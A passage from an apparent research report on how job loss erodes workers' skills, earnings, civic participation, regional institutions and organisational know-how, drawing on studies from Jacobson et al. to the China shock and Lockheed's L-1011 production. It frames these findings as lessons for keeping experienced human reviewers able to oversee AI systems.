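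| Freise and colleagues, Europe | Lost a job at 50 to 65 | Mainly memory for words | Median 1.3 years | Close to zero |
| Dinerstein and colleagues, Greece | Teachers, mostly new | Pupils' exam scores | Often 3 or 4 years | 4.3% of skill lost per year |
| Edin and Gustavsson, Sweden | Adults of working age | Understanding everyday documents | Up to 3.5 years or more | About 5 percentiles lost per year |

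The distinction between general and task-specific skill fits every row of the table except the Swedish one. That exception may arise because document reading depends more on work than the abilities in the German test do. People often read forms and instructions at work, but few jobs involve listing animals, as the German test does. The obvious way to check would be to test the same unemployed people on both their general abilities and their old job, but no study in the table did this.

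Career stage could explain the results almost as well. In the Greek district data, only 1 percent of the teachers had more than four years of experience. Cohen and colleagues suggest that unemployment may harm skills mainly in the young, which would fit the finding from memory research that people retain what they have learned thoroughly. Edin and Gustavsson found no differences between age groups, but with 73 people out of work they could have detected only very large ones. The Greek study is the only one in the table that measured performance in a job and also the only one made up mostly of beginners, so we cannot tell from it which of these accounts for the loss. For experienced workers, the best available figure is the 17.2 percent estimate, and the true value could be zero.

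Length of absence explains much less. Swedes who had been out of work for about a year had lost some literacy, while Germans out for the same time had no measurable loss in maths or memory, and neither did Americans who stayed unemployed for up to ten years. A longer absence probably makes any loss bigger, but it does not explain why some groups had no measurable loss.

The most useful explanation may be that people lose skills they stop using, which could also account for the gap between general and task-specific skill. Someone without a job still adds up bills, reads letters and remembers names, but very little in daily life resembles teaching a class of thirty or reviewing dosing software.

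Many of the Greek teachers kept up some practice. In a separate survey of 200 current and former teachers, 54 percent had given private lessons while they waited, and 39 percent had worked outside education, for example as waiters. If the lessons helped, teachers who stopped entirely would have lost more than 4.3 percent a year. The survey cannot show whether those who gave lessons came back as better teachers than those who worked outside education.

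In the American data, retired people lost general skill and unemployed people did not, although both had stopped working. Looking for a job may keep people mentally active in ways that retirement does not, or a sudden illness may have pushed some people into retirement and also damaged their memory. The surveys of unemployed people tested their abilities but did not record how much they used them from day to day, so the surveys can't show which explanation is right.

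The hospital's reviewer, laid off three years ago, can probably still do the arithmetic of rounding doses. Knowing where dosing software tends to break is closer to what the Greek teachers lost. If that knowledge faded at the same rate as theirs, about 88 percent of it would be left after three years, and someone with fifteen years' experience might keep more. A reviewer who spent those years checking code for a volunteer project might have lost very little.

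## What lasting marks does job loss leave?

People who lose a long-held job often earn less for decades, even after they return to steady work. Economists call this kind of lasting harm "scarring". Governments record workers' pay but rarely test their abilities, so economists know far more about what displaced workers earn than about what they can still do. Much of the lasting pay loss has causes other than a loss of competence.

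### How economists measure scarring

Suppose the hospital's reviewer earned 50,000 dollars a year, lost the job, and five years later earns 42,000. The loss is more than 8,000 dollars, because a similar reviewer who kept their job has had raises in the meantime and now earns 54,000:

loss = (50,000 − 42,000) + (54,000 − 50,000) = 12,000 dollars, or 24 percent of the old salary

The reason the reviewer left also matters, because a firm that dismisses one or two people may pick its weakest workers. Researchers therefore focus on mass layoffs, in which a firm typically cuts at least 30 percent of its staff.

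*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) set the pattern for this research. The study used 13 years of quarterly pay records from Pennsylvania to follow people who had spent at least six years with one employer and left between 1980 and 1986. Six years after a mass layoff, these workers still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss of 25 percent of their old pay. Their earnings showed little sign of recovery after the third year. People who left healthier firms recovered within three to five years.

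Laid-off workers' pay began to slip about three years before they lost their jobs. Pay also slipped for coworkers who kept their jobs, so the estimated loss was about a fifth smaller when Jacobson and colleagues used those coworkers as the comparison group.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or younger who had been in their job for at least three years. Men who lost their job in a recession earned 39 percent less than expected in the first year, and still earned 15 to 20 percent less ten to twenty years later. Men laid off in good times earned 25 percent less than expected in the first year and about 10 percent less in the long run.

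Over twenty years, the average man lost 1.4 years of his old pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent when he lost the job, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. These totals discount future pay by 5 percent a year, so $1,000 lost in the twentieth year counts as about $400. They are also partly extrapolated, because many of the men had lost their jobs too recently for the records to cover twenty years.

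The link with unemployment is worrying for anyone who expects AI to displace many people at once. But the earlier recessions ended, and most of these workers found other jobs. If AI took over most of the jobs that displaced workers could move to, we could infer little from the records of the 1980s about how they would fare.

The choice of comparison group affects all these figures. Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who stayed at the same firm until at least the end of 1986. Some displaced workers would have quit or lost their jobs later anyway, so comparing them with people who stayed can exaggerate the damage. But the study also dropped anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages in Pennsylvania. That excluded people who had moved away or retired, and the long-term jobless, whose skills are the most likely to have gone unused.

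### How much of the lost pay is lost skill?

Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced factory workers took a large pay cut even when they found a new job in exactly the same industry, which suggests that lost industry skills weren't the main cause. After six years, these workers earned 20 percent less than expected. Those who moved to a different kind of manufacturing earned 18 percent less, and only those who left manufacturing altogether lost much more, at 38 percent.

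One possible explanation for lower pay after job loss is that some employers pay all their workers more than other employers do for similar work. Economists estimate this premium by comparing people's pay before and after they change jobs. If workers of all kinds get a raise when they join a firm and a pay cut when they leave, the firm probably pays a premium. A worker who loses a job at such a firm may take a large pay cut without having become less capable.

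In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (2018), Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury tested this explanation on 2,690 people in Washington State who lost long-held jobs around the Great Recession. Five years later, these workers earned 16 percent less than a comparison group. Washington records hours as well as pay, so the researchers could attribute about 70 percent of the loss to lower hourly wages and the rest to fewer hours.

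Lost employer premiums, the extra that some firms pay their workers in general, explained only 17 percent of the fall in hourly wages. Most of the displaced workers had moved to employers that paid the same premium or a higher one. Another 57 percent of the fall came from losing a good match, meaning that workers had earned more at the old firm than their usual pay and the firm's premium would predict. They might have suited the firm unusually well, or its pay rules might have favored people in their role.

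The remaining 26 percent covers anything that built up during the old job, such as seniority and detailed knowledge of the firm, plus any stigma from the layoff. The hospital reviewer's familiarity with one dosing program would mostly fall in this share. The method can't separate that knowledge from a seniority bonus.

In Germany, by contrast, a lower employer premium accounted for the largest part of the wage loss among low-wage workers laid off from manufacturing. *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing and Structural Change* (Helm, Kügler and Schönberg, 2025) covers almost 228,000 people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1990 and 2004. Among these low-wage workers, those who moved to services such as shops, hotels and restaurants took a wage cut of 14.9 percent, of which 13.0 points came from the lower premium. Those who stayed in manufacturing lost 4.7 percent.

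High-wage workers had more trouble finding another job that suited them as well. Four years after the layoff, lost premiums and the various kinds of skill and experience explained only about half of their pay cut. Helm and colleagues think this explains why their results differ from those of the American study, since its Washington sample had few factory workers and many people from finance. Skilled reviewers would probably resemble the high-wage group.

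The German study also estimated the loss of three kinds of skill. The loss of occupation-specific skill was large at first and shrank as people gained experience in their new line of work. The loss from missed general experience started small and grew, and after six years the two losses were about equal. The loss of knowledge specific to one workplace was minor.

Helm and colleagues estimated people's skill without testing anyone. They multiplied the years each person had spent in an occupation by what employers usually pay for such experience. When someone changes occupation, the count restarts from zero. A programmer who becomes a bus driver is therefore counted as losing all occupation-specific skill immediately, even though they can still read code. The estimate for general experience has a similar problem, because it combines skill that faded while people were out of work with skill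 they never had the chance to gain.

| Reason for the lower pay | What it implies about competence |
|---|---|
| The new employer pays everyone less | No loss |
| The new job suits the worker less well | Probably no loss, but some skill may go unused |
| The new occupation doesn't reward the old skill | No loss at first, then decay through lack of practice |
| The worker spent months or years without a job | Missed practice, and perhaps some decay |

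Pay can also overstate how much competence someone has kept. If the programmer had become a well-paid estate agent, the earnings records would show a full recovery even as the programmer's ability to review dosing software faded. The tests of unemployed people's abilities are better evidence of competence than any of these wage studies, though they are smaller and mostly cover general skill.

### What employers assume about the unemployed

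Some of the harm comes from what employers believe about people who have been out of work. In *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo measured this by sending fictitious résumés to employers in 100 American cities and varying how long the applicant had been unemployed. The experiment used 12,054 résumés and 3,040 job openings, according to *Dependence Duration and Labor Market Conditions*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials.

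In an experiment with fictitious job applicants, those with longer spells out of work were less likely to be offered an interview, and most of the decline came in the first eight months. Because the applicants were invented, actual loss of skill can't explain the decline. A real applicant with the same gap could be rejected before anyone found out what they could do.

Employers may still be right on average to suspect that a long gap means weaker skills. But the decline was steeper in cities where jobs were plentiful. There, an employer may wonder why nobody else has hired the applicant, while in a slump an employer can infer less from a long gap. If AI displaced many skilled people at once, a gap on a résumé might therefore count against them less, though they would also have fewer jobs to apply for.

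Other experiments have not consistently found the same effect. For *Determinants of Callbacks to Job Applications* (2016), Farber, Silverman and von Wachter sent out fictitious applications for office support jobs from experienced, college-educated women. The length of unemployment did not affect the chance of a reply, but being 50 or older reduced it, as did holding a low-level job in the meantime. Their slides, *Audit Study of Application Callbacks* (2016), list two other American experiments, one that found a penalty in the first six months and one that found none, and a Swedish experiment that found no effect for graduates.

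The hospital's reviewer could pay the rent by driving a delivery van, but the penalty for stopgap jobs might make a hospital less willing to take the reviewer back.

### Who recovers and who doesn't

An average loss of 25 percent could mean that every worker lost a quarter of their pay, or that a quarter of workers lost all of it. To distinguish such cases, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusters and Casualties*, followed about 15,500 West Germans whose firms closed between 2000 and 2005. They compared each one with several similar workers whose earlier pay had followed the same path.

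One of the firms installed and repaired heating and air conditioning. Three years after it closed, its 30 workers in the study were earning less than their comparison workers, by an average of about 38 percent of their old pay. About a third of the 30 had an immediate, steep loss, and only some of those recovered. Many others soon caught up with their comparison workers, and a few overtook them.

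Across all the closures, the average worker lost 1.26 years' pay over the following five years. The most common loss was much smaller, about three months' pay (0.28 years). About 3,600 people, almost a quarter, earned more than their comparison workers.

Hanushek and colleagues conclude that most displaced workers recover quickly. But they also ranked the workers by loss and divided them into ten equal groups, and in the six worst-hit groups average pay did not return to its earlier path within the five years studied. Losses are spread very unevenly, so most workers can lose more than the most common amount.

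Age, education, sex, occupation, town and former employer together explained only 17 percent of the differences in losses. Some of the rest must be luck, since people's pay also varies when their firm stays open. But pay diverged from the comparison pay much more among the displaced workers than among similar people who had kept their jobs.

*Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (2025), a shorter account by the same researchers, compares the quarter of workers who lost least ("adjusters") with the quarter who lost most ("casualties"). Both groups eventually changed firms, occupations and regions about equally often. The adjusters made these changes straight away and then settled, while the casualties spent longer out of work and then moved between unstable, badly paid jobs. Changing early may have limited the adjusters' losses, or they may have been able to change early because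 they already had good offers, for example in another city.

Many people who recovered from job loss did so by changing occupation, so their recovery is not necessarily good for oversight. A society could have few people lastingly harmed by job loss and still lose most of its experienced reviewers to other work.

Using Swedish data, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026) found that earnings losses varied as much among workers of the same age and schooling as between such groups (*The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*). Workers who were already vulnerable lost the most, and industry and local job markets explained much of the difference between workplaces. Athey, Simon and colleagues are more optimistic than Hanushek and colleagues about finding the people who need help.

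In September 2026, only 1.1 percent of the American labour force had been looking for a job for 27 weeks or more, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026). That rate has barely moved since August 2025. But these long-term unemployed have made up a growing share of all unemployed people since early 2023, which in the past has usually happened only after a recession. Among unemployed mid-career workers with at least four years of college, the long-term share rose from 22 percent in 2018 and 2019 to 29 percent. Many potential reviewers of AI systems belong to this group. The figures do not show whether AI is responsible, and they leave out people who have stopped looking or taken worse jobs.

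### Marienthal

Voters need enough time and interest to follow arguments about what AI should do. Losing a job gives people time, but they may not use it to read or take part in politics. The best-known evidence for this comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna whose textile mill closed at the end of the 1920s. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published their study of it in 1933 as *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* ("The Unemployed of Marienthal").

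When their team arrived in late 1931, about three quarters of the village's 478 families had nobody in regular work. Loans from the workers' library had fallen by almost half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper had fallen by about 60 percent, despite a reduced price for the unemployed, while subscriptions to a lighter, less political paper had fallen by only 27 percent. Political and social clubs had lost members too.

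The researchers asked villagers to write down how they spent the day. Many of the men could hardly account for the hours between getting up and the midday meal. The women had also lost their wages, but they still had households to run, and their days stayed more structured.

The villagers were also very poor. Relief payments were small and eventually ran out, and anyone who took casual work could lose them. Monthly income per adult was about 34 schillings in the families the researchers called "unbroken" and 19 in those they called "apathetic", so poverty could explain much of what the researchers saw. The study also had no comparison village, and when a whole community loses its employer, its clubs may decline even for people who still have jobs.

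### Do unemployed people take less part in politics?

Unemployed people vote less than people with jobs in many countries, but some of them already voted less before they lost their jobs. Surveys that follow the same people over time can help separate the effect of unemployment from these earlier differences. Patrick Emmenegger, Paul Marx and Dominik Schraff used a long-running German household survey in *Off to a Bad Start* (2017) and found that unemployment in early adulthood caused a lasting drop in people's interest in politics. Job loss later in life had no comparable effect. Political interest seems to form early and then change little, so a generation that never got a first job could be harder to involve in politics than one that lost its jobs at 45.

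In *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizing Force* (2014), Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky found that turnout in American elections was higher where unemployment was higher. This does not necessarily conflict with the evidence of withdrawal, because high unemployment may bring out people who still have jobs and fear losing them, or who are angry with the government, while the unemployed themselves stay at home.

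A drop in income alone seems to have little effect on political involvement. In *Income Changes Do Not Influence Political Involvement in Panel Data from Six Countries* (2022), Sebastian Jungkunz and Paul Marx followed the same people over time and found that changes in their income had almost no effect. Poorer people are less involved, but the gap probably opens in childhood or comes from other differences between them and richer people. This casts some doubt on poverty as the explanation for what happened in Marienthal, although few people in these surveys were as poor as the families there.

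### What people do with the extra time

In *Time Use During the Great Recession* (2013), Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis used diaries of people's activities over a full day to measure how Americans spent the working hours they lost. Of every ten hours of paid work lost, about five went to leisure, mostly sleep and television. Another three went to unpaid work at home, such as cooking and repairs, and less than one went to job search. Time spent on education, health and childcare also rose.

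This gives little reason to hope that people without jobs would spend most of their free time keeping up professional skills. But most of them expected to work again and had less money in the meantime, and nobody gave them a reason to practise.

An American trial shows what happens when people get money without losing their jobs. OpenResearch, a non-profit research organisation, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois 1,000 dollars a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people received 50 dollars a month. OpenResearch assigned the amounts by lottery.

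In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that the larger payment reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week. Leisure time increased the most. Education and training showed no clear overall rise, but showed signs of one among younger recipients. In a companion paper, David Broockman and colleagues found little effect on political participation.

The trial can't show how people would live with the money and no job. Most recipients kept working, so they kept their colleagues and routine. They also knew the payments would stop after three years, which would have made giving up a career risky.

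### Money, status and routine

Jahoda later argued that a job provides much more than pay. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside their family, involves them in a shared purpose and gives them a place in society. If these benefits matter as much as money, generous income support would prevent only part of the harm.

In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb isolated the effect of status by studying long-term unemployed Germans who reached retirement. They had no job before or after, so their days hardly changed, and on the whole their incomes didn't either. Yet they became markedly more satisfied with life. It seems being a pensioner is respectable in a way that being unemployed is not. If so, people displaced by AI might suffer less in a society where hardly anyone was expected to have a job.

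In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated money from work more directly, through an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees who lived in camps in Bangladesh and were not allowed ordinary jobs. One group received a weekly payment, a second did paid work for the same amount, and a third got neither. Paid work improved mental well-being substantially more than the money alone. When the researchers later offered more work without pay, two thirds of the working group were willing to do it.

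A refugee camp is very different from a rich country with generous benefits, and the experiment doesn't show whether people valued the routine, the company or the sense of being useful. Well-being is also different from competence. Unemployed Americans became more depressed and lonely without doing any worse on tests of memory and arithmetic. A laid-off reviewer with a comfortable income could be content but too badly out of practice to spot a wrong dose.

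## What happened in regions that lost their industry?

A region that loses its main employer can lose the people and institutions that skilled workers rely on, as well as the workers' skills. Suppose a company that employs 800 people in a town to make medical software closes. In the first year, hardly any of them forget how to do their work, but some of the best younger staff move to other cities. House prices fall, so the town collects less property tax and leaves the health inspector's post empty. The college drops its software course because graduates can't find work nearby. The union branch that raised complaints about unsafe workloads loses most of its members, and the newspaper, short of advertising, stops sending a reporter to hospital board meetings. A reviewer at the local hospital may still have a job and the necessary skills, but has fewer people to ask for advice and fewer places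 to report a problem.

The evidence is good on jobs, population and public budgets, and much thinner on colleges, unions and newspapers.

### The China shock

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 percent in 1991 to 17.6 percent in 2015. American areas that made furniture, toys or textiles faced much cheaper competitors, while Chinese imports hardly affected tourist cities such as Orlando. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) uses this contrast to compare 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work.

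They measured an area's exposure by looking at which industries employed its people and how fast Chinese imports grew in each:

exposure = sum over all industries of (share of local jobs × rise in Chinese imports as a percentage of the American market)

Suppose 20 percent of an area's jobs are in furniture, where the growth in imports equaled 15 percent of the market, and 5 percent are in toys, where it equaled 30 percent. The area's exposure is 0.20 × 15 + 0.05 × 30, or 4.5 percentage points. North Hickory, a furniture-making area in North Carolina, had an exposure of 4.4.

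Imports can also grow because American factories are failing for other reasons, so the researchers used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. If Chinese furniture was also selling well in Germany and Australia, the cause was probably in China.

China's share of the American market stopped growing around 2010, but the damage to employment lasted. Autor and colleagues estimate that by 2019 imports from China had reduced the share of working-age Americans with factory jobs by 1.54 percentage points, or 55 percent of the total decline since the start of the century. About 86 percent of that loss carried through to the overall employment rate, because other industries did not add enough jobs to make up for it. An area at the 75th percentile of exposure to these imports lost about 12 more factory jobs per 1,000 working-age adults because of them than an area at the 25th percentile.

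Among people born in the United States, only those aged 25 to 39 moved away in measurable numbers. The areas that lost people were mainly the better-educated ones, where each extra point of exposure reduced the working-age population by about 9 percent by 2019 and the effect on average incomes had faded by 2016. In areas with few graduates, people stayed, other businesses cut jobs along with the factories, and incomes remained lower. In North Hickory, one of these areas, 43 percent of working-age adults had a factory job in 2000 and under 16 percent had a degree.

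Economists still disagree about how large the losses were. *You Autor Know* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, lists several later studies that changed the method and found effects on factory jobs about half as large. It also objects to national totals based on comparisons between areas, which show only how much worse one area did than another. Such comparisons would miss any benefit that cheap Chinese parts brought to factories everywhere. This is a good reason to doubt the 55 percent figure, but a weaker reason to doubt that exposed areas fell behind the rest, which is the more relevant finding for a town that has lost its software company.

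### Jobs came back, mostly for other people

In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied these areas again, using payroll records that follow individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. They could therefore tell whether a place recovered because its workers did or because new people arrived. The table shows the effect of being one standard deviation more exposed than average.

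| Effect, compared with less exposed areas | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs, per 100 working-age adults in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, per 100 working-age adults in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, per 100 working-age adults in 2000 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Percentage of working-age adults with a job | −1.4 points | about −1 point |

By 2019 these areas had gained jobs, but a smaller share of their people were working. This can happen when the population grows faster than the number of jobs. For example, if an area has 1,000 working-age adults, 700 of them employed, and gains 45 adults and 21 jobs, its employment rate falls from 70 to 69 percent (721 of 1,045). However, the 2019 estimate for the employment rate is uncertain, and the true effect could be zero.

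More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. These jobs went largely to people who had been too young to work in 2000 and to immigrants in their first American job. Graduates accounted for more than 95 percent of the net gain in employment, but 62 percent of the gain was in jobs that paid in the bottom third of the national range.

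By 2010, the employment rate of people who had worked in these regions' factories in 2000 had fallen by nearly one percentage point compared with factory workers elsewhere. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but more of them worked in low-paying industries, and they had become less likely to take a job in another area.

A region can recover its jobs without recovering its old skills. Total employment in the exposed areas recovered, but factory employment was still falling in 2019, mainly because fewer young people without degrees were starting factory jobs. Many older workers stayed until they retired, but few young people were learning the old trades. If AI had the same effect on software review, a town might have plenty of new jobs in nursing homes but nobody to replace its last reviewer.

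The 2021 study found that exposure reduced the number of immigrants in an area, while the 2025 study found that it increased the number of immigrants starting work there. These results may differ because the 2021 study adjusted for each area's initial education, age and immigrant share, while the 2025 study adjusted mainly for region and the share of factory jobs. The lasting loss of factory jobs, which appears in both studies, is therefore a more reliable finding than the size of the later recovery.

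### Less money for public services

American local governments raise about 61 percent of their revenue themselves, and roughly four fifths of their tax income comes from property. Feler and Senses (2017), in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, found that this reliance on local revenue makes their services vulnerable when an industry declines. As house prices and business activity fall, property and sales taxes bring in less, and local governments cut spending.

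Feler and Senses estimate that for every extra 1,000 dollars of Chinese imports per worker, spending per resident fell by 7.7 percent on welfare, 6.8 percent on public housing, 2.4 percent on public transport and 0.9 percent on education. These imports rose by an average of 1,839 dollars per worker between 2000 and 2007, according to the American Enterprise Institute's article.

Spending on public safety, such as police and fire services, did not change, but property crime rose by 3.5 percent as poverty and unemployment increased. Students also stayed in education longer because there was less work for people without qualifications, and the number of students per teacher rose. An institution can therefore become less able to do its job without any change in its budget. If a city kept the same five people checking AI systems while the number of systems doubled, each system would get half as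 much attention.

State and federal governments made up only part of the lost revenue. They allocate much of their aid by formulas based on population and poverty, so it does not rise automatically when a town's tax income falls. State aid helped less when the rest of the state was also in trouble, because the state's own revenue had fallen.

*A Replication of “Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods”* (Wang, Spreen and Yang, 2022) repeated the analysis and found that the results generally held when the sample was built differently. The results may not apply outside the United States, because most other rich countries pay for more of their local services from national taxes than the US does.

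### The coalfields' missing unemployed

Britain closed most of its coal mines in the 1980s and early 1990s, yet registered unemployment in the coalfields did not rise. Beatty and Fothergill (1996), in *Labour market adjustment in areas of chronic industrial decline*, used census data to work out where the miners had gone. Every lost job has to show up somewhere:

jobs lost = people who moved away or commuted further + people who found other local work + people who left the labour force + rise in unemployment

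If a village lost 1,000 pit jobs, 300 men might move or commute, 300 might find other work nearby, and 400 might stop looking for work. Registered unemployment would not rise. Beatty and Fothergill found a large group of men who had stopped looking, many of them on sickness benefits or in early retirement. In 1995 Fothergill told Times Higher Education that official unemployment in pit villages was 10 to 15 percent, but the real rate among men could be 30 percent.

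According to *Welfare reform and recession*, a review of British research, job losses in industrial areas first raised unemployment, and more men left the labour force and claimed sickness benefits only later. Many then stayed on those benefits. *Mining communities, unemployment and incapacity benefits* (2006) quotes a Sheffield Hallam University report which found that 336,000 working-age adults in the English and Welsh coalfields were claiming incapacity benefits in mid-2004, while only 67,000 were claiming unemployment benefits.

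The claimants could still have been genuinely ill. Mining damages backs and lungs, and a man with a bad back may manage in a job he already has but struggle to get a new one. The 30 percent figure is an estimate of how many would have worked if there had been jobs, so it is much less certain than the number of claims.

Something similar happened in the American areas exposed to Chinese imports. Autor and colleagues found in 2021 that government payments to residents rose there, mostly through Social Security and Medicare, which people generally qualify for by retiring or by being too ill or disabled to work. Payments from programmes meant for poor households hardly changed.

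If AI displaces people on a large scale, the unemployment rate may again miss many of them. A government counting the experienced reviewers it could call on would also have to look among early retirees and people on disability benefits. Those on disability benefits may be wary of practising their old job, in case it counts as evidence that they can work.

### Youngstown and Allentown

In 1975 Youngstown, Ohio, and Allentown, Pennsylvania, were mid-sized steel cities with similar histories and workforces. Both then lost most of their steel industry. In Allentown, existing companies changed their business, new ones started, and outsiders invested, while Youngstown kept declining.

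In *Why the Garden Club Couldn't Save Youngstown*, Safford attributes the difference to how the two cities' leaders were connected. A local blog post, *why the garden club couldn't save youngstown (part III)* (2006), describes the method. Safford searched historical records for everyone who had been an officer or board member of a major local organisation in 1950 or 1975, including companies, banks, universities, religious groups and cultural societies. Someone who sat on the boards of both a bank and a university linked the two, and Safford used such links to map who could easily reach whom.

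Youngstown had civic groups, but they were closely tied to the steel companies and declined with them, according to Hamilton College's *Wharton Professor Provides Insight into Rise and Fall of Rust Belt Cities*, a report on a talk by Safford. Allentown's groups depended less on steel. A garden club whose members all come from the same few steel families adds few new connections, because those families already know one another through business. A board with a banker, a union official and a university president gives them a way to act together when the mill closes.

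Safford's timing strengthens the argument. Youngstown's worst closures began in 1977, so they cannot have caused differences that already existed in 1975.

But with only two cities, any difference between them could explain the outcome equally well. Allentown is close to New York and Philadelphia, while Youngstown lies between Cleveland and Pittsburgh, which were losing industry themselves. Youngstown's first big mill closed with almost no warning, whereas Bethlehem Steel kept making steel near Allentown until 1995, which gave people there much longer to adjust. The pair is also interesting because the two cities ended up so different, and there may be other towns that collapsed despite being well connected or recovered despite being poorly connected. Autor and colleagues could test the role of education across 722 areas, but testing Safford's explanation in the same way would require similar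 maps for dozens of towns.

Safford's account is still useful as a description of how institutions can fail together. Suppose a university department, a patients' group and a trade magazine all monitor medical software, and all get most of their money from one software company. If that company closes, all three may close too, even though they looked like independent checks.

### When a shock reaches every region

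North Hickory, the coalfields and Youngstown were all in countries where most other places were still working normally. Those places could take in people who left, send new workers, and pay taxes that supported benefits and grants. People elsewhere also still knew how to do the work. In 2010, an American factory could still find an experienced furniture maker, if necessary abroad, because the work had moved to China, where people were learning to do it well. When work goes to an AI system, there may be no new group of people anywhere learning to do it.

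Transfers of public money have a similar limit. If one of ten equally rich towns loses 20 percent of its revenue, the other nine can make up the loss by giving a little over 2 percent of theirs. If all ten lose 20 percent, none has money to spare. Feler and Senses found a mild form of this problem in states where many areas suffered at the same time. A national government can borrow to cover a loss that a town cannot, but not indefinitely if the revenue never comes back.

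It is also unclear whether education would protect regions again. In the China shock, regions with more graduates did better, partly because industries that hire graduates were growing nationally. AI can now do much of the work those industries hire graduates for. If it displaces programmers and lawyers before carers and electricians, cities like Raleigh might do worse than towns like North Hickory.

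There is one large difference in AI's favour. Chinese imports made the exposed areas poorer, and the 2021 study cites models in which the gain for the country as a whole was positive but small. AI could raise total output by far more, and part of the extra income could pay for displaced people and for the institutions that oversee AI. Whether it does depends on what governments tax. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 15 percent, and AI raises output from 100 to 120 while wages fall from 60 to 40:

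before: 60 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.15 = 24

after: 40 × 0.30 + 80 × 0.15 = 24

Output has grown by a fifth, but tax revenue hasn't grown at all, and more people need support. With a higher tax on profits, or a bigger rise in output, the government's extra revenue would exceed the extra cost of support. It could then pay people to stay in practice, which no town council could do during the China shock. But if the people with fifteen years of experience have retired and nobody has replaced them, the government can't immediately restore that experience by spending more.

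AI could also displace workers in only some occupations. If it displaced most software reviewers but few nurses or engineers, much of the economy would go on as before, and the records of these regions would be a fairly good guide to what would follow. They become less reliable the more kinds of work AI takes over at once.

### Local government, regulators and courts

The findings on public services apply most directly to American local governments. A city that buys software to screen benefit claims needs staff who can question the vendor, but the tax revenue that pays them falls when jobs disappear. Judging by what happened to police and schools, the staff will most likely remain but have too much to check.

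National regulators are less exposed to this problem, since falling house prices in one town barely affect their budgets. They are more likely to struggle to recruit. After a local shock, a regulator such as the EU's AI Office can hire from regions that still have the industry, but after a broad shock there may be no such regions left. The Youngstown case suggests a further risk for regulators that rely on outside watchdogs, because those watchdogs may all depend on the same industry. This is a conjecture from one pair of cities.

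None of these studies looked at courts separately. Hard times probably bring courts more cases about debt, evictions and crime, so like the police, they could face more work with no more money. Courts also rely on expert witnesses. After a mill closes, a judge can still call a steel engineer from another state. But in a dispute over a child's overdose after a broad AI shock, there might be no one in any state who could read the dosing program and explain where it went wrong.

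## How do organisations forget how to do things?

An organisation can lose an ability that none of its staff has forgotten. At the hospital, changing the dosing program safely depends on a pharmacist who remembers past near misses, a weekly meeting between the pharmacist and the programmers, a manual, a pump manufacturer that answers questions about units, and a room of old pumps for testing. If the manufacturer closes or a manager cancels the meeting, everyone still knows as much as before, but the next change is riskier.

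Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly divides a capability into materials, know-how, shared meanings and institutions. In a "weak" decline, these parts survive but nobody is using them together, so the decline can be straightforward to reverse. In a "strong" decline, the parts are gone, for example because the experts have died and the owners have scrapped the equipment.

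Manuals often fail to restore a lost ability because their writers leave out what every colleague already knows and seldom explain why a rule exists. The management researchers Easterby-Smith and Lyles point out that organisations can forget the reasons for their own routines. A new programmer who finds an unexplained exception in the dosing code may delete it.

### Lockheed's airliner

Aircraft workers usually need less time for each plane as they gain experience. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose, although Lockheed had not significantly changed how it built the planes.

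Output had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Benkard's explanation is that a company's experience drains away unless it keeps building:

experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes built last month

A company with the experience of 100 planes would have to build four a month to maintain it. If it built only one a month, its experience would fall towards 25 planes. The figure of 0.96, the share of experience kept from one month to the next, is an estimate from the data. At that rate, a company that built nothing for a year would lose 39 percent of its experience. By Benkard's estimates of learning, its next plane would then take roughly 36 to 43 percent more labour.

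Organisations probably forget more through layoffs and staff turnover than through poor memory. Lockheed often could not rehire the people it had laid off. Its union contract also let senior workers move into other jobs ahead of junior colleagues, so one vacancy could put as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Only about 70 percent of the experience gained on one plane carried over to a version of it with a shorter body.

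*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes a reply by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, who think Benkard overstated the forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's rival, and knew that a plane takes longer to build when parts arrive late. When they allowed for parts shortages and strikes, forgetting played a much smaller role. However, they had no Lockheed data on shortages, so they used a substitute measure.

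They also found that costs rose only slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. But supervisors keep working during a strike and the strikers come back afterwards, so this is good evidence that an organisation recovers quickly if it keeps its people, but weak evidence about what happens after mass layoffs.

### The Liberty ships

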